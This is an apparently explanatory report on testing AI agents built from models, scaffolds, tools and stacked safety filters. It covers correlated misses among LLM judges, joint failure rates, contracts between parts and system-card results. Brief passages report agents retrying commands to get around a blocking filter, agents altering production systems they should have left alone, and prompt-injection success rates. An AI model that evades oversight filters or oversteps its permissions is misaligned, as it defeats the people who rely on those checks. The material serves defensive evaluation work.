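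A reading above 1 doesn't always mean that the second filter helps. Suppose one filter misses 5% of bad actions and another misses 50%, including all of that 5%. The weaker filter adds nothing, yet the formula gives 1.62 because the weaker filter's miss rate raises the average. Yang therefore reports the lowest value that each pair's miss rates allow. When referrals count as misses, that minimum is below 1.2 for every pair, and the groups still differ clearly, with 1.86 to 2.09 layers for the rule layer with a judge and 1.22 to 1.44 for two judges.

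Yang also tested whether a filter's accuracy alone predicts what it adds. For each possible set of three judges, Yang counted the bad actions that all three missed and an additional filter caught. The table adds up the counts from the four sets, so one action can count up to four times.

| Additional filter | Miss rate alone | New catches (referrals count as misses) | New catches (referrals count as catches) |
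|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with extra rules for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 | 21 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

The miss rates in the second column count referrals as misses. The rule layer and the average judge are about equally accurate, but in the stricter count the rule layer adds four times as many catches. Adding the cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but added no catches to the whole stack, because at least one of the three judges already caught every action that the new rules caught. A filter's test score can therefore improve without any change in what gets past the whole stack. The list of 50 patterns works differently from the judges, but it missed most bad actions of any kind, so being different isn't enough on its own.

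### Referrals to a human

The last two columns differ mainly because GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 bad actions to a human, while the other filters each referred between 2 and 17. GPT-5.5 is by far the best judge if referrals count as catches, with 1.4% of bad actions missed, but it is an ordinary one if they count as misses, which raises its miss rate to 9.8%.

Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals counted as catches or misses, and each time GPT-5.5 looked better when they counted as catches. For example, pairs of judges from different companies seemed noticeably more independent than pairs from one company, but half of that advantage disappeared when referrals counted as misses. Neither way of counting is right for every system. If an employee examines each referred payment, a referral may prevent a loss, but if nobody does, the outcome depends on whether the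 scaffold holds the payment or sends it.

### What the rule layer's result covers

Yang's actions were fixed in advance, and nobody adapted them to the filters. So the low joint rate for the rule layer and a judge doesn't predict how the pair would do against someone who studies both.

Even without such a person, Yang's data don't show that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Only two actions got past both the rule layer and GPT-5.5 when referrals counted as catches, too few to rule out a strong association. Yang set a standard for near-independence before running the test, and none of the four rule pairs met it.

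The rule layer also had advantages it would not have everywhere, because Yang's project wrote the test actions and had added rules after some of them exposed gaps. On 87 bad actions in areas the standard rules didn't cover, such as cloud services, the rule layer missed 53%. Even if its misses were independent of its partner's, a filter with that miss rate would let through about half of what its partner misses. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every filter missed most cases, the rule pairs were only about midway between complete overlap and independence. The judge pairs were still closer to complete overlap.

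In Yang's logs, an older version of the model answered 50 of the 112 batches of requests to the Opus judge, instead of the version Yang had requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field naming the model that had answered. Yang therefore tested more than one configuration of the stack, although the rule layer's misses showed no clear link to either version's misses.

### Judges from different companies

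A team that already has one judge might choose its second from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models in another collection, the figures were 42% and 13%.

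When two models both answered wrongly, they agreed more often if they came from the same company, by 2 percentage points in the first collection and 7 in the second. Both figures are adjusted for accuracy, and the second is also adjusted for other features such as design. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. These figures don't give a joint miss rate, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong. They matter most for a panel that chooses among several answers, because identical errors can win a vote that scattered errors would split.

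Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 employers screened the same applicants for the same job and each interviewed its top quarter. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap is legitimate, since a person unsuited to the job should rank low everywhere. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is much less likely to get an interview elsewhere than if the models made errors independently.

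Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel directly. Nine models from seven companies judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. For each of 1,000 pairs, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The measure is the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel has 2.18 effective votes. More judges with the same φ could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

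The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, their verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. When the judges compared chatbot answers instead, the panel was right far more often (92.7%), but it still had about two effective votes and was right less often than the best single judge (95.5%).

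Using a different type of model as a judge doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with two classifiers that return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, using material such as essays and chatbot replies. On one classifier's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched its wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Sending the classifiers' uncertain cases to a language model therefore raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

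That result is consistent with the low overlap between Yang's rule layer and judges. The rule layer is a list of text patterns, which works very differently from a language model, whereas at least one of the two classifiers is an adapted language model. Some of the shared errors may also reflect grading conventions that the human graders followed but the rubric didn't include.

A lower correlation may also change little in practice. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. For error rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors,

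joint rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Simple classifiers extracted each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families (separately developed lines of models) lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the joint rate fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the joint rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the benefit is small. If both models accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% at the original correlation reduces it to 6.8%. A less similar judge that makes more mistakes can therefore be a worse second filter than a similar judge that makes fewer.

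### Hard cases or shared training

Two judges may miss the same cases because those cases are hard for any judge, or because both learned from similar data and have the same blind spots. Researchers try to separate these explanations by estimating how hard each case is and calculating how much of the overlap this difficulty explains.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and now old open model, miss the same harmful requests. An automated attacker tried to get 100 requests past each safeguard separately. One safeguard stopped nearly everything. Among the other six, the pairwise correlation between which requests succeeded averaged 0.585. This doesn't by itself show that the safeguards share a weakness, because repeated runs against the model with no safeguard correlated at 0.620.

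Yang cites an earlier version of this study as evidence that every measurable pair of safeguards tended to fail together. The revised version still finds correlated failures but no longer attributes them to the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that the attacker reworded each request for each safeguard, so these correlations don't show whether two safeguards miss the same input. When they gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts, the failures of two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the prompts.

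Estimates of how much difficulty explains vary widely:

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Share explained by difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, pairs of judges | Misses by the other two judges | 54% or 62% |
| Yang, pairs of judges | Misses by the other two judges and the rule layer | 32% or 48% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna | Attacker's success with no safeguard | 71% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Llama 2 | Attacker's success with no safeguard | 34% |
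| Kohli | Disagreement among people | 7% |

Yang's figures come in pairs, one for each of the two ways of counting referrals. Yang explains the extra joint misses, while Alotaibi and Ahmed explain the correlation and Kohli explains the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

How difficult a case is depends on who is judging it. If similar training gives all four of Yang's judges the same blind spot, then when the calculation compares two of them, the other two judges' misses will make the affected cases look hard, and the overlap will be attributed to difficulty. Kohli's measure has the opposite weakness, because a sentence pair that is easy for people but confuses every language model looks easy, which leaves the overlap unexplained. Dividing the cases more finely by human disagreement raises the share of Kohli's gap that difficulty explains from 7% to 13.5%.

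Models from the same company or with the same design agree more with each other, which suggests that shared origins matter. Accurate models also agree more with each other, but this may be either because they have learned the same blind spots or because they get only the hardest questions wrong, including those with one especially tempting wrong answer.

Wrong labels can also make filters appear to miss the same cases. If a test set marks a harmless action as dangerous, every good filter will allow it, and the test will record a joint miss. Labels from a language model can hide real shared misses, because any mistake the model shares with the filters will count as a correct verdict. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) raises a related concern that some statistical guarantees for chains of judges limit only how far the results depart from another language model's verdicts, not from the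 truth.

None of these studies trained otherwise identical filters on different data and compared their misses on the same cases, which would be a more direct test.

### False alarms from several filters

If any one filter can stop a payment, the share of honest payments stopped is at least the highest false-alarm rate of any single filter and at most the sum of all the rates. With ten filters that each stop 2% of honest payments, the total is between 2% and 20%, or about 18% if the false alarms are independent. Overlap among false alarms lowers this total, whereas overlap among misses makes it more common for every filter to miss the same bad payment.

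Filters that rarely miss the same bad cases may still raise false alarms on the same harmless ones. When Yang added a fifth judge, built on a DeepSeek model, its misses had almost no correlation with the rule layer's (0.06). But on 246 harmless actions, the judge and the rule layer each raised 17 false alarms, and six actions triggered both, about five more than expected by chance. Together they stopped 28 harmless actions. This pattern rests on only six shared cases, so it may not hold for other judges or actions.

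Because fraud is rare, a second filter with even a low false-alarm rate can stop many honest refunds. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refunds, of which 100 are fraudulent, and uses the two filters from the easy-and-hard example. Suppose also that each filter stops 2% of honest refunds, independently of the other.

| | Frauds newly caught | Honest refunds newly stopped | Honest refunds stopped per fraud caught |
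|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 90 | 198 | 2 |
| Second filter | 3 | 194 | 60 |

The second filter does as well as the first on every test that measures one filter alone. It looks much worse here because few frauds are left for it to catch, while almost all the honest refunds still reach it.

Adding up separately measured false alarms can also underestimate the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless requests, each written as the counterpart of a harmful one. When tested one at a time, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of the requests. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Two of the safeguards change how the model produces its answer rather than just blocking requests, and together they caused refusals that neither caused by itself. The stack also refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests.

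## How to combine tests of models, scaffolds, tools and filters

Alotaibi and Ahmed found the 23 extra refusals only because they ran their seven safeguards together. Component evaluations are still useful alongside tests of the assembled agent, because end-to-end tests also miss failures and give little information about what to repair.

### What a test of the whole agent leaves out

Finding rare failures takes many runs. An agent with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n independent runs without a failure, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So, as with joint misses, n runs without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/n. For the refund shop, 300 clean runs rule out a rate above 1%, and 3,000 rule out a rate above 0.1%. These limits hold only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. Rewording ten requests 300 times each gives much weaker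 evidence than running 3,000 different requests.

A correct result can also hide mistakes. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model, on three simulated cloud-computing jobs, three times each. In one job, a storage folder with sensitive data had been open to the public for five days, and the agent had to secure it without cutting off authorized services. The agent completed the task every time, so a test that checked only the folder would have recorded three successes. But it followed the required order of checks and actions only 33% of the time, retrieved only 13% of the stored information it needed, and never looked up dependencies before acting.

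The opposite error occurred in another job, where the agent had to cut costs by shutting down little-used servers. Company policy required approval for the shutdowns. The agent stopped to ask for it, so its completion rate was 0%.

Two errors can also cancel each other out. The old model left out sales tax and the scaffold's 10% adjustment made up for it, so an end-to-end test would have passed until the shop changed the model.

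Some dangerous combinations may never come up in the test. Suppose one request in 500 involves two broken items from the same order, as in the lamp example. A test of 300 randomly chosen requests has a 55% chance of including none. Even if the test produces a $160 refund that no employee reviewed, the result alone doesn't show whether to change the scaffold, the model or the filter.

A developer can narrow these gaps by working through the following steps in order:

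1. State the claim and the boundary of the system.
2. Fix and record the configuration.
3. Test each part on the inputs it will receive.
4. Locate faults by oracle substitution.
5. Test chosen combinations of two or three parts.
6. Measure the filters together on the same cases.
7. Run the whole agent on realistic tasks.
8. Decide which changes require new tests.

### The claim and the configuration

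"The filter catches 90% of our test frauds" and "the agent sends fewer than one bad payment in 1,000 runs" need different evidence. If the system being evaluated includes the employee who reviews payments above $100, the shop has to measure how often that employee approves a bad one. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the state had evidence about the whole selection process, but the Court wanted an answer about the exam.

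*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) sets out a ladder that links what an evaluator tested to the broadest claim the test can support. Zhao and Wei devised it for recruiting software, and the last column of this table adapts it to the refund agent.

| Unit tested | Claim about recruiting software | Parallel claim about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Field | It extracts the right facts from a résumé | The scaffold extracts the right order number and amount |
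| Pair | It predicts whether one candidate fits one job | The model correctly decides whether one claim fits the policy |
| List | It finds the suitable candidates and ranks them well | A search finds every earlier refund on the order |
| Case | Evidence supports its assessment of a candidate | The records support the decision on the whole request |
| Trajectory | It finishes the work within its permissions and recovers from errors | The agent pays the right person once, within its limits |
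| Outcome | Employers hire people who perform well and stay | The shop loses less money, and customers receive what it owes them |

Zhao and Wei ask evaluators to draw conclusions only up to the most consequential unit for which they have evidence. The units are ordered by how much of the system and its effects a test covers, not by the quality of the study, so a careful test of one field can be better science than a careless study of outcomes.

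Even evidence about outcomes supports claims only about what the researchers varied. Zhao and Wei discuss a field experiment in which Jabarian and Henkel randomly assigned job applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Compared with human interviews, AI interviews raised the rate of job offers by 12%, and the rates of starting work and staying at least a month by 18%. Human recruiters still evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. The experiment therefore supports a claim about AI interviewing for that company's mostly entry-level service jobs, but it doesn't show that AI can choose employees.

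Once the claim is clear, the shop should record the exact model version, prompts, scaffold code, tools and their permissions, filter thresholds and memory contents. It should also log which model answered each call, since an older version answered many of the requests in Yang's test of judges. If the agent saves memories, the shop should restore the same starting memory before each run, or earlier test cases will change the results of later ones. These records let someone else repeat the test, but they don't extend the result to any other configuration.

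### Testing parts on the inputs they will receive

The shop can get realistic inputs for a component evaluation by running the agent, saving what each stage passes to the next, and using those records as test cases. For the payment filter, the test cases would be payments the agent proposed, along with the scaffold's summaries and any errors in them.

Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes a related method for a system that routes each question to one or more specialized agents, which look up documents and write an answer. Microsoft's engineers tested the routing first. They then evaluated the document search and the final answer only on questions that had gone to the right agents, so that they wouldn't blame the search for a routing mistake. By working on the most damaging routing errors, they raised routing accuracy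 from the 70% range to the high 80s.

The drawback of this method is that each stage's score depends on which cases reach it, just as a hiring test's results depend on who passed the earlier hurdles. Suppose the router sends 750 of 1,000 questions to the right agent, and the search finds the right documents for 675 of them (90%). Engineers then improve the router so that it sends 880 questions to the right agent. If the 130 additional questions are harder and the search succeeds on only 91 of them (70%), its overall score falls to 87% (766 of 880), even though the search hasn't changed and now finds the right documents for more questions than before.

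The method also does not test how later stages handle misrouted questions. Microsoft warns that such questions can lead to plausible but incorrect answers, so a developer should test separately whether an agent that receives a question by mistake detects the error or answers anyway.

Testing a part on recorded inputs measures the conditional rate needed in a calculation for the whole agent. It can't show how later stages will react to the part's errors, and the recordings go out of date when an earlier stage changes.

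### Correct inputs for a fruit-fly experiment

Oracle substitution helps find which stage causes a failure. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined it with tests of every stage and of the whole pipeline. The scientific question was whether using light to alter the activity of certain nerve cells changes how fruit flies walk.

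Answering the question takes seven stages of software. The first six track each fly's body in video, align the tracks, compute features of the flies' behavior, recognize walking, locate 21 points on each body and divide each leg's motion into steps. The last tests statistically whether ten genetic lines of flies differ from a control group. These programs take a specialist between hours and months to write. The researchers gave each stage to coding agents as a separate task and compared the results with human annotations or with software that scientists already trust. They also asked agents to build the whole pipeline, sometimes from a description of the goal alone and sometimes with the instructions for all seven stages.

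Agents reliably solved several stages as separate tasks, but none passed the last stage when they had to build the whole pipeline. Body tracking seemed the most likely cause, since no agent had passed it in any of 12 separate trials. To test this, Horstmann and colleagues took the pipelines that agents had built from the full instructions and replaced the tracking results with correct ones. They then gave the last stage correct results from all the earlier stages. The table shows the average score on the last stage, where 1 is a pass, and the number of trials passed.

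| Input to the last stage | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Last stage as a separate task | 1.00 (3 of 3) | 0.73 (1 of 3) |
| The agent's own pipeline | 0.47 (0 of 3) | 0.30 (0 of 3) |
| The same pipeline with correct body tracking | 0.53 (0 of 3) | 0.33 (0 of 3) |
| The same pipeline with correct results from all earlier stages | 0.93 (2 of 3) | 0.83 (1 of 3) |

Correct tracking barely helped, so bad tracking was not the only cause. It may still have done harm, because errors in the other stages could have spoiled the result even with correct tracking. Testing whether bad tracking alone is enough to ruin the analysis would require correcting every earlier stage except tracking, but the researchers made only the two substitutions in the table.

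Correcting all the earlier stages recovered most of the loss, so most of the error came from those stages. Horstmann and colleagues also infer that Claude Code wrote a weaker last stage when it had to build the whole pipeline, because its score stayed below 1.00. But the evidence for that inference is weak because it comes from a single trial. An average of 0.93 over three trials, with the spread they report, means that two trials scored 1.00 and one scored 0.8.

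Inherited errors don't explain all of the decline. The researchers graded three of the earlier stages on separate test data, so mistakes in previous stages couldn't affect those scores. Claude Code scored 1.38 for locating body points as a separate task but 0.70 within the pipeline, and Codex's score fell from 1.36 to 0.25. Nearly half of the model files that agents submitted for two of the stages didn't follow the required format, although the instructions were the same as in the separate tasks. The agents also took shortcuts, such as training a model for less time. The same agent can therefore do a stage worse when it is part of a longer job, and testing that stage alone won't reveal this, however realistic the inputs are.

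The study covers one pipeline, with three trials per agent and task, so its numbers don't transfer to other agents, but its design does. The refund shop could take a set of cases that ended in wrong payments, replace the scaffold's list of claims with a correct one and run the remaining stages again. It should also rerun the same cases unchanged, because a language model's output varies and some failed cases will succeed on a second attempt. Without that comparison, the shop would credit those successes to the corrected list.

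The substituted output also has to be correct, which isn't guaranteed even in mature fields. While preparing their tests, Horstmann and colleagues found bugs in the scientists' own software that peer review had not caught. If a stage has many acceptable outputs, such as a plan or a summary, the tester has to choose one, and the result may depend on the choice.

Replacing a component with a perfect substitute shows the most a system could gain, but not how much a realistic repair would achieve. Nushi and colleagues, who had workers correct the stages of a photo-captioning system, suggest inserting only some of the corrections to simulate such a repair. The output of earlier stages also limits what a correction can do. The workers could pick a better caption only if the system had produced one, and for about a fifth of the images none of its ten best captions was satisfactory. Correcting all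 three stages for 1,000 images and judging the results cost $1,850.

### Combinations of two and three parts

Oracle substitution starts from a known failure. To find interaction failures in the first place, a developer has to run parts together. Ten memories, ten prompts and ten tools already form 1,300 combinations, so the developer needs a way to cover many of them in few tests.

Software testers use covering arrays for this. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes these as sets of tests that together include every combination of a chosen number of settings. Suppose the shop wants to add a new memory, a new prompt and a new tool. There are eight ways to switch these three updates on and off, but four configurations are enough to cover every pair of settings:

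| Configuration | New memory | New prompt | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The four rows contain all four combinations of off and on for any two columns. The reduction in tests grows with the number of versions. With ten memories, ten prompts and ten tools, 100 well-chosen configurations cover all 300 pairs, because each configuration tests three pairs. Free programs such as ACTS and PICT generate these sets.

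None of the four configurations in the table has all three updates on, so this test would miss a failure that needs all three. Zhang and colleagues found 18 such failures. To cover every combination, the shop would have to test all eight configurations, or 1,000 if each of the three parts had ten versions.

A covering array determines which configurations to test, not which requests to send, so the shop should also write requests that use each risky pair of parts together. It should concentrate on pairs in which one part can supply what the other needs to do damage, such as a tool that edits bank details and a tool that sends money. If a configuration fails, switching its updates off one at a time will show which ones the failure depends on. If all the chosen combinations pass, that rules out only the interactions that those tests could trigger.

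### Two filters and one bad payment in a thousand

A joint test of the filters can greatly change the estimated failure rate of the whole agent. Suppose that in 2% of its runs the refund agent proposes a bad payment, meaning one that is fraudulent or wrong. The first filter misses 10% of these. The second filter also misses 10% when the shop tests it alone, but it misses 50% of the bad payments that get past the first. The failure rate of the whole agent is then

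2% × 10% × 50% = 0.1%.

If the shop used the second filter's solo miss rate, it would calculate 2% × 10% × 10% = 0.02%. It would expect 20 bad payments in 100,000 runs, but the agent would send 100.

The shop could try to measure this by running the agent and counting failures. A test of 500 runs would probably be useless, because an agent with a 0.1% failure rate gets through 500 runs without a failure 61% of the time. Over 3,000 runs, that agent has a 95% chance of failing at least once. To support the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.02%, the shop would need 15,000 runs without a failure. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.02% would pass that test only 5% of the time, so the true rate has to be well below 0.02% for the agent to be likely to pass.

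Multiplying the stages' rates takes fewer runs. Suppose the shop runs the agent 5,000 times and finds 100 proposals for bad payments. It then gives both filters the same 1,000 bad payments, taken from past cases or invented. The first filter misses 100 of these, and the second misses 50 of those 100. The estimate is again 0.1%. For a product of rates that come from separate counts, the relative error is approximately

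√(sum of (1 − rate) / (number of failures counted)).

Here the relative standard error is √(0.98/100 + 0.90/100 + 0.50/50), or 17%, which gives a 95% range of about 0.07% to 0.14%. If the shop instead counted the bad payments that went out in the same 5,000 runs, it would expect to find five, with a 95% range of about 0.03% to 0.23%. Direct counting would take about 35,000 runs to be as precise as multiplying the rates.

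All of the added precision comes from the 1,000 extra payments. If the shop used only the 100 bad proposals from its own runs, it would expect ten to pass the first filter and five to pass both. Multiplying the rates would then give 100/5,000 × 10/100 × 5/10, which is the same as the direct count of 5 in 5,000.

So the calculation depends on how closely the extra payments resemble those the agent proposes. If the extra payments are easier to recognize, and the two filters together actually miss 10% of the agent's bad payments instead of 5%, the failure rate is 0.2%. That is outside the calculated range, which accounts only for random sampling error. Testing a million more payments of the same kind would narrow the range without making it more accurate.

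### Running the assembled agent

The end-to-end test can check a calculation like this one. If the shop expects five bad payments in 5,000 runs and finds 15, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the test payments were too easy or the parts interact in a way that the earlier tests missed. If the shop finds six, that is weak evidence that the calculation is right. It also shows that the parts work together on these tasks, which no component evaluation can establish.

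The tasks should include cases that the component tests probably left out, such as long conversations, several claims in one message, earlier refunds, tools that time out and payments that the agent can retry after a filter blocks them. The shop should grade the important steps as well as the final state, as Akshathala and colleagues did with the exposed folder.

A language model can't reliably do all of this grading. In the third job in their study, several agents had to find out why a payment service had slowed down. According to the logs, the agents completed the task in 33% of runs, never consulted company policy before acting, and sometimes changed production systems they should have left alone. A language-model judge that received the logs still scored the job 100% for completion, safety, memory use and reasoning. In the folder job, a judge agent that designs its own tests gave the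 working agent a pass on all six, although the working agent had often acted before completing its checks. The researchers found these problems by applying fixed rules to the logs, but only because they had specified the required steps in advance.

Running an agent thousands of times may cost less than one might expect. An average run in the study took three minutes and cost about six cents, so 3,000 runs would cost about $190 and 15,000 about $930. Writing thousands of realistic requests and establishing the right outcome for each would probably cost a small shop much more. The runs would also be expensive for an agent that works for hours on one programming task.

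### Contracts between parts

Each result so far applies to one configuration. To avoid retesting everything after each change, engineers can write an assume-guarantee contract for each part, which specifies the result the part must produce when its inputs meet stated conditions. If every part fulfills its contract, and each guaranteed result meets the next part's input conditions, the contracts together imply a property of the whole system.

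*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to an automatic emergency brake in a simulated car. The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the vehicle ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow. When both conditions hold, two of the three readings are close to the true distance, so the middle reading must be close too, whatever the camera's reading is. Vin and colleagues prove this and use their simulated tests for the remaining conditions, such as snow or a narrow vehicle ahead. With the same amount of computing, they get a stronger guarantee than they would from testing the whole system.

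Their method also tracks uncertainty. If independent tests give 95% confidence in each of three contracts, the confidence that all three hold is 0.95³, or about 86%. To have 95% confidence overall, an engineer would need about 98.3% for each. The final guarantee applies to the simulated car, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between the simulation and a real road to later work.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose contracts for agents built on language models. Their example is a robot that visits residents of a care home. The first layer checks whether the robot's plan follows the caregiver's instructions and the home's rules, such as not disturbing people during rest periods. The second checks whether current conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure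 is under way. The third controls movement, for example by stopping the robot when someone steps into the corridor. They argue that one filter can't do all three jobs because the information each job needs becomes available at a different time.

If the layers keep their promises with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, all three do so with a probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If three layers each succeed on 99% of tasks, the minimum share of tasks that are safe is 97%. Multiplying conditional rates gives the exact figure, as with hurdles and filters. The paper also gives a formula that adds to the minimum the rates at which each pair of layers fails together. The result is a maximum, not the tighter minimum the paper claims. If all three layers fail on the same 1% of tasks, the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%, although only 99% of the tasks are safe.

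The robot is safe only if every layer works, so for given failure rates it is better for the layers to fail on the same tasks. The shop's two fraud filters differ because either one is enough to protect the shop, so the danger is fraud that both miss.

The proposal offers an argument and a design but no experiment, and its main difficulty is stating the conditions. Some are easy to write for the refund agent. The contract for the payment tool could guarantee that the tool sends a payment exactly once if the order exists and the total refunded on it doesn't exceed its price. A program can check both conditions, and this contract would stop the agent from refunding an order twice. The base model's contract might guarantee a decision that follows the policy if the scaffold's summary contains everything relevant to the claim, but no program can reliably check that condition. Testers can also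 overlook a condition. Few developers would have thought to require that a safety filter's input contain no harmless Wikipedia passages before someone tried adding them.

Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge much of this. An engineer can say that a sensor reading is five centimeters off, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far apart two instructions are in meaning. Two instructions can differ by one word and have opposite meanings. Without such a measure, it is hard to specify which inputs a contract covers or how much its guarantee weakens when an input falls slightly outside its conditions. The probabilities are also hard to estimate, and the uncertainty grows with every layer. Because each step of an agent's run depends on the earlier ones, 20 steps from one run are not 20 independent tests.

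Contracts are therefore most useful for the parts of an agent that are ordinary software, such as tools, permissions and spending limits. For the parts that depend on a language model, contracts clearly record the assumptions behind a test, but their promises are no more reliable than the test itself.

### Which changes require new tests

Vin and colleagues point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of the whole, whereas with contracts engineers have to retest only the parts that changed. That works if the new part keeps the old promise and the old conditions still describe its inputs. For the refund agent, the consequences depend on the change:

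| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A faster payment tool that accepts and returns the same data | The tool's own tests and a brief run of the whole agent |
| A new first filter | That filter's tests and the joint test of both filters |
| A new saved memory | Combinations of that memory with the prompts and tools that use it |
| A new base model | All stages that receive its output, the joint filter test, the risky combinations and the whole agent |

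Replacing the first filter changes which bad payments reach the second, so the second filter's conditional miss rate changes even if nobody touches that filter. A new base model can change almost everything, and Bensalem and colleagues note that their contracts would keep the same form but developers would have to estimate every probability again from new runs.

The shop also can't add the old model's clean runs to the new model's. If it completed 2,900 runs without a failure before the upgrade and 100 after, it can't claim a failure rate below 0.1%, because the 100 new runs alone rule out only rates above 3%.

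## What developers, outside evaluators and regulators test in practice

When an AI company releases a new language model, it often publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities, its behavior in safety tests and the safeguards around it. The same model may then run in different configurations, including a chat service, a coding agent and other companies' products, such as the shop's refund agent.

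### One model in several configurations

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much the tested unit can vary within a single report. Codex, listed in the table, is OpenAI's coding agent.

| Test | What OpenAI ran | What OpenAI concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult requests based on real conversations | The model without system-level safeguards | The model responds at least as safely as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol |
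| Attempts to talk the model out of refusing | The model without production safeguards | One layer of protection has become stronger |
| Office work in realistic applications | The model with and without instructions on when to ask the user | It causes fewer unintended outcomes |
| Past coding tasks from OpenAI's staff | The model in the production Codex scaffold, with simulated tools | Serious misbehavior inside OpenAI should roughly halve |
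| Search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system | The model in the standard Codex scaffold, with up to 64 helper agents | The model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability |

OpenAI tests the model without filters to check that its underlying behavior is acceptable. The results are useful in case a filter fails, but they probably overstate how often customers will get a harmful answer. OpenAI also chose difficult requests for the test, so the failure rates don't describe ordinary use. The test also can't detect unnecessary refusals that the safeguards cause.

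The office tasks show how much one added part can affect the outcome. OpenAI gives its deployed agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when to get the user's approval before acting, such as before a purchase. The table shows how often each model caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, in tasks designed to provoke mistakes.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
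|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy (the default for users) | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol goes wrong 5.5 times as often as Astra without the policy and 2.7 times as often with it, which is the configuration users get. Sol does slightly better than Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it, though differences this small may be chance. The policy more than halves the older models' failure rates but barely changes Astra's, so a developer couldn't have predicted how much it would help Astra from how much it helped Sol.

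Another OpenAI test examines how a model responds when a filter blocks a command. The filter is Auto-review, a judge in Codex that can also tell the agent not to try anything similar. Each run started just after a block. Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. The test directly measures these retries, which make a filter's error rate on single requests misleading. It doesn't measure how often Auto-review approves a dangerous command in the first place.

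The number of attempts also matters when comparing results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. In OpenAI's test, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, ran 1,810 different attacks against a version with safeguards enabled and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time. Harder attacks, or some scenarios being much more vulnerable than others, could explain the remaining difference, so these two figures don't show whether the safeguards helped.

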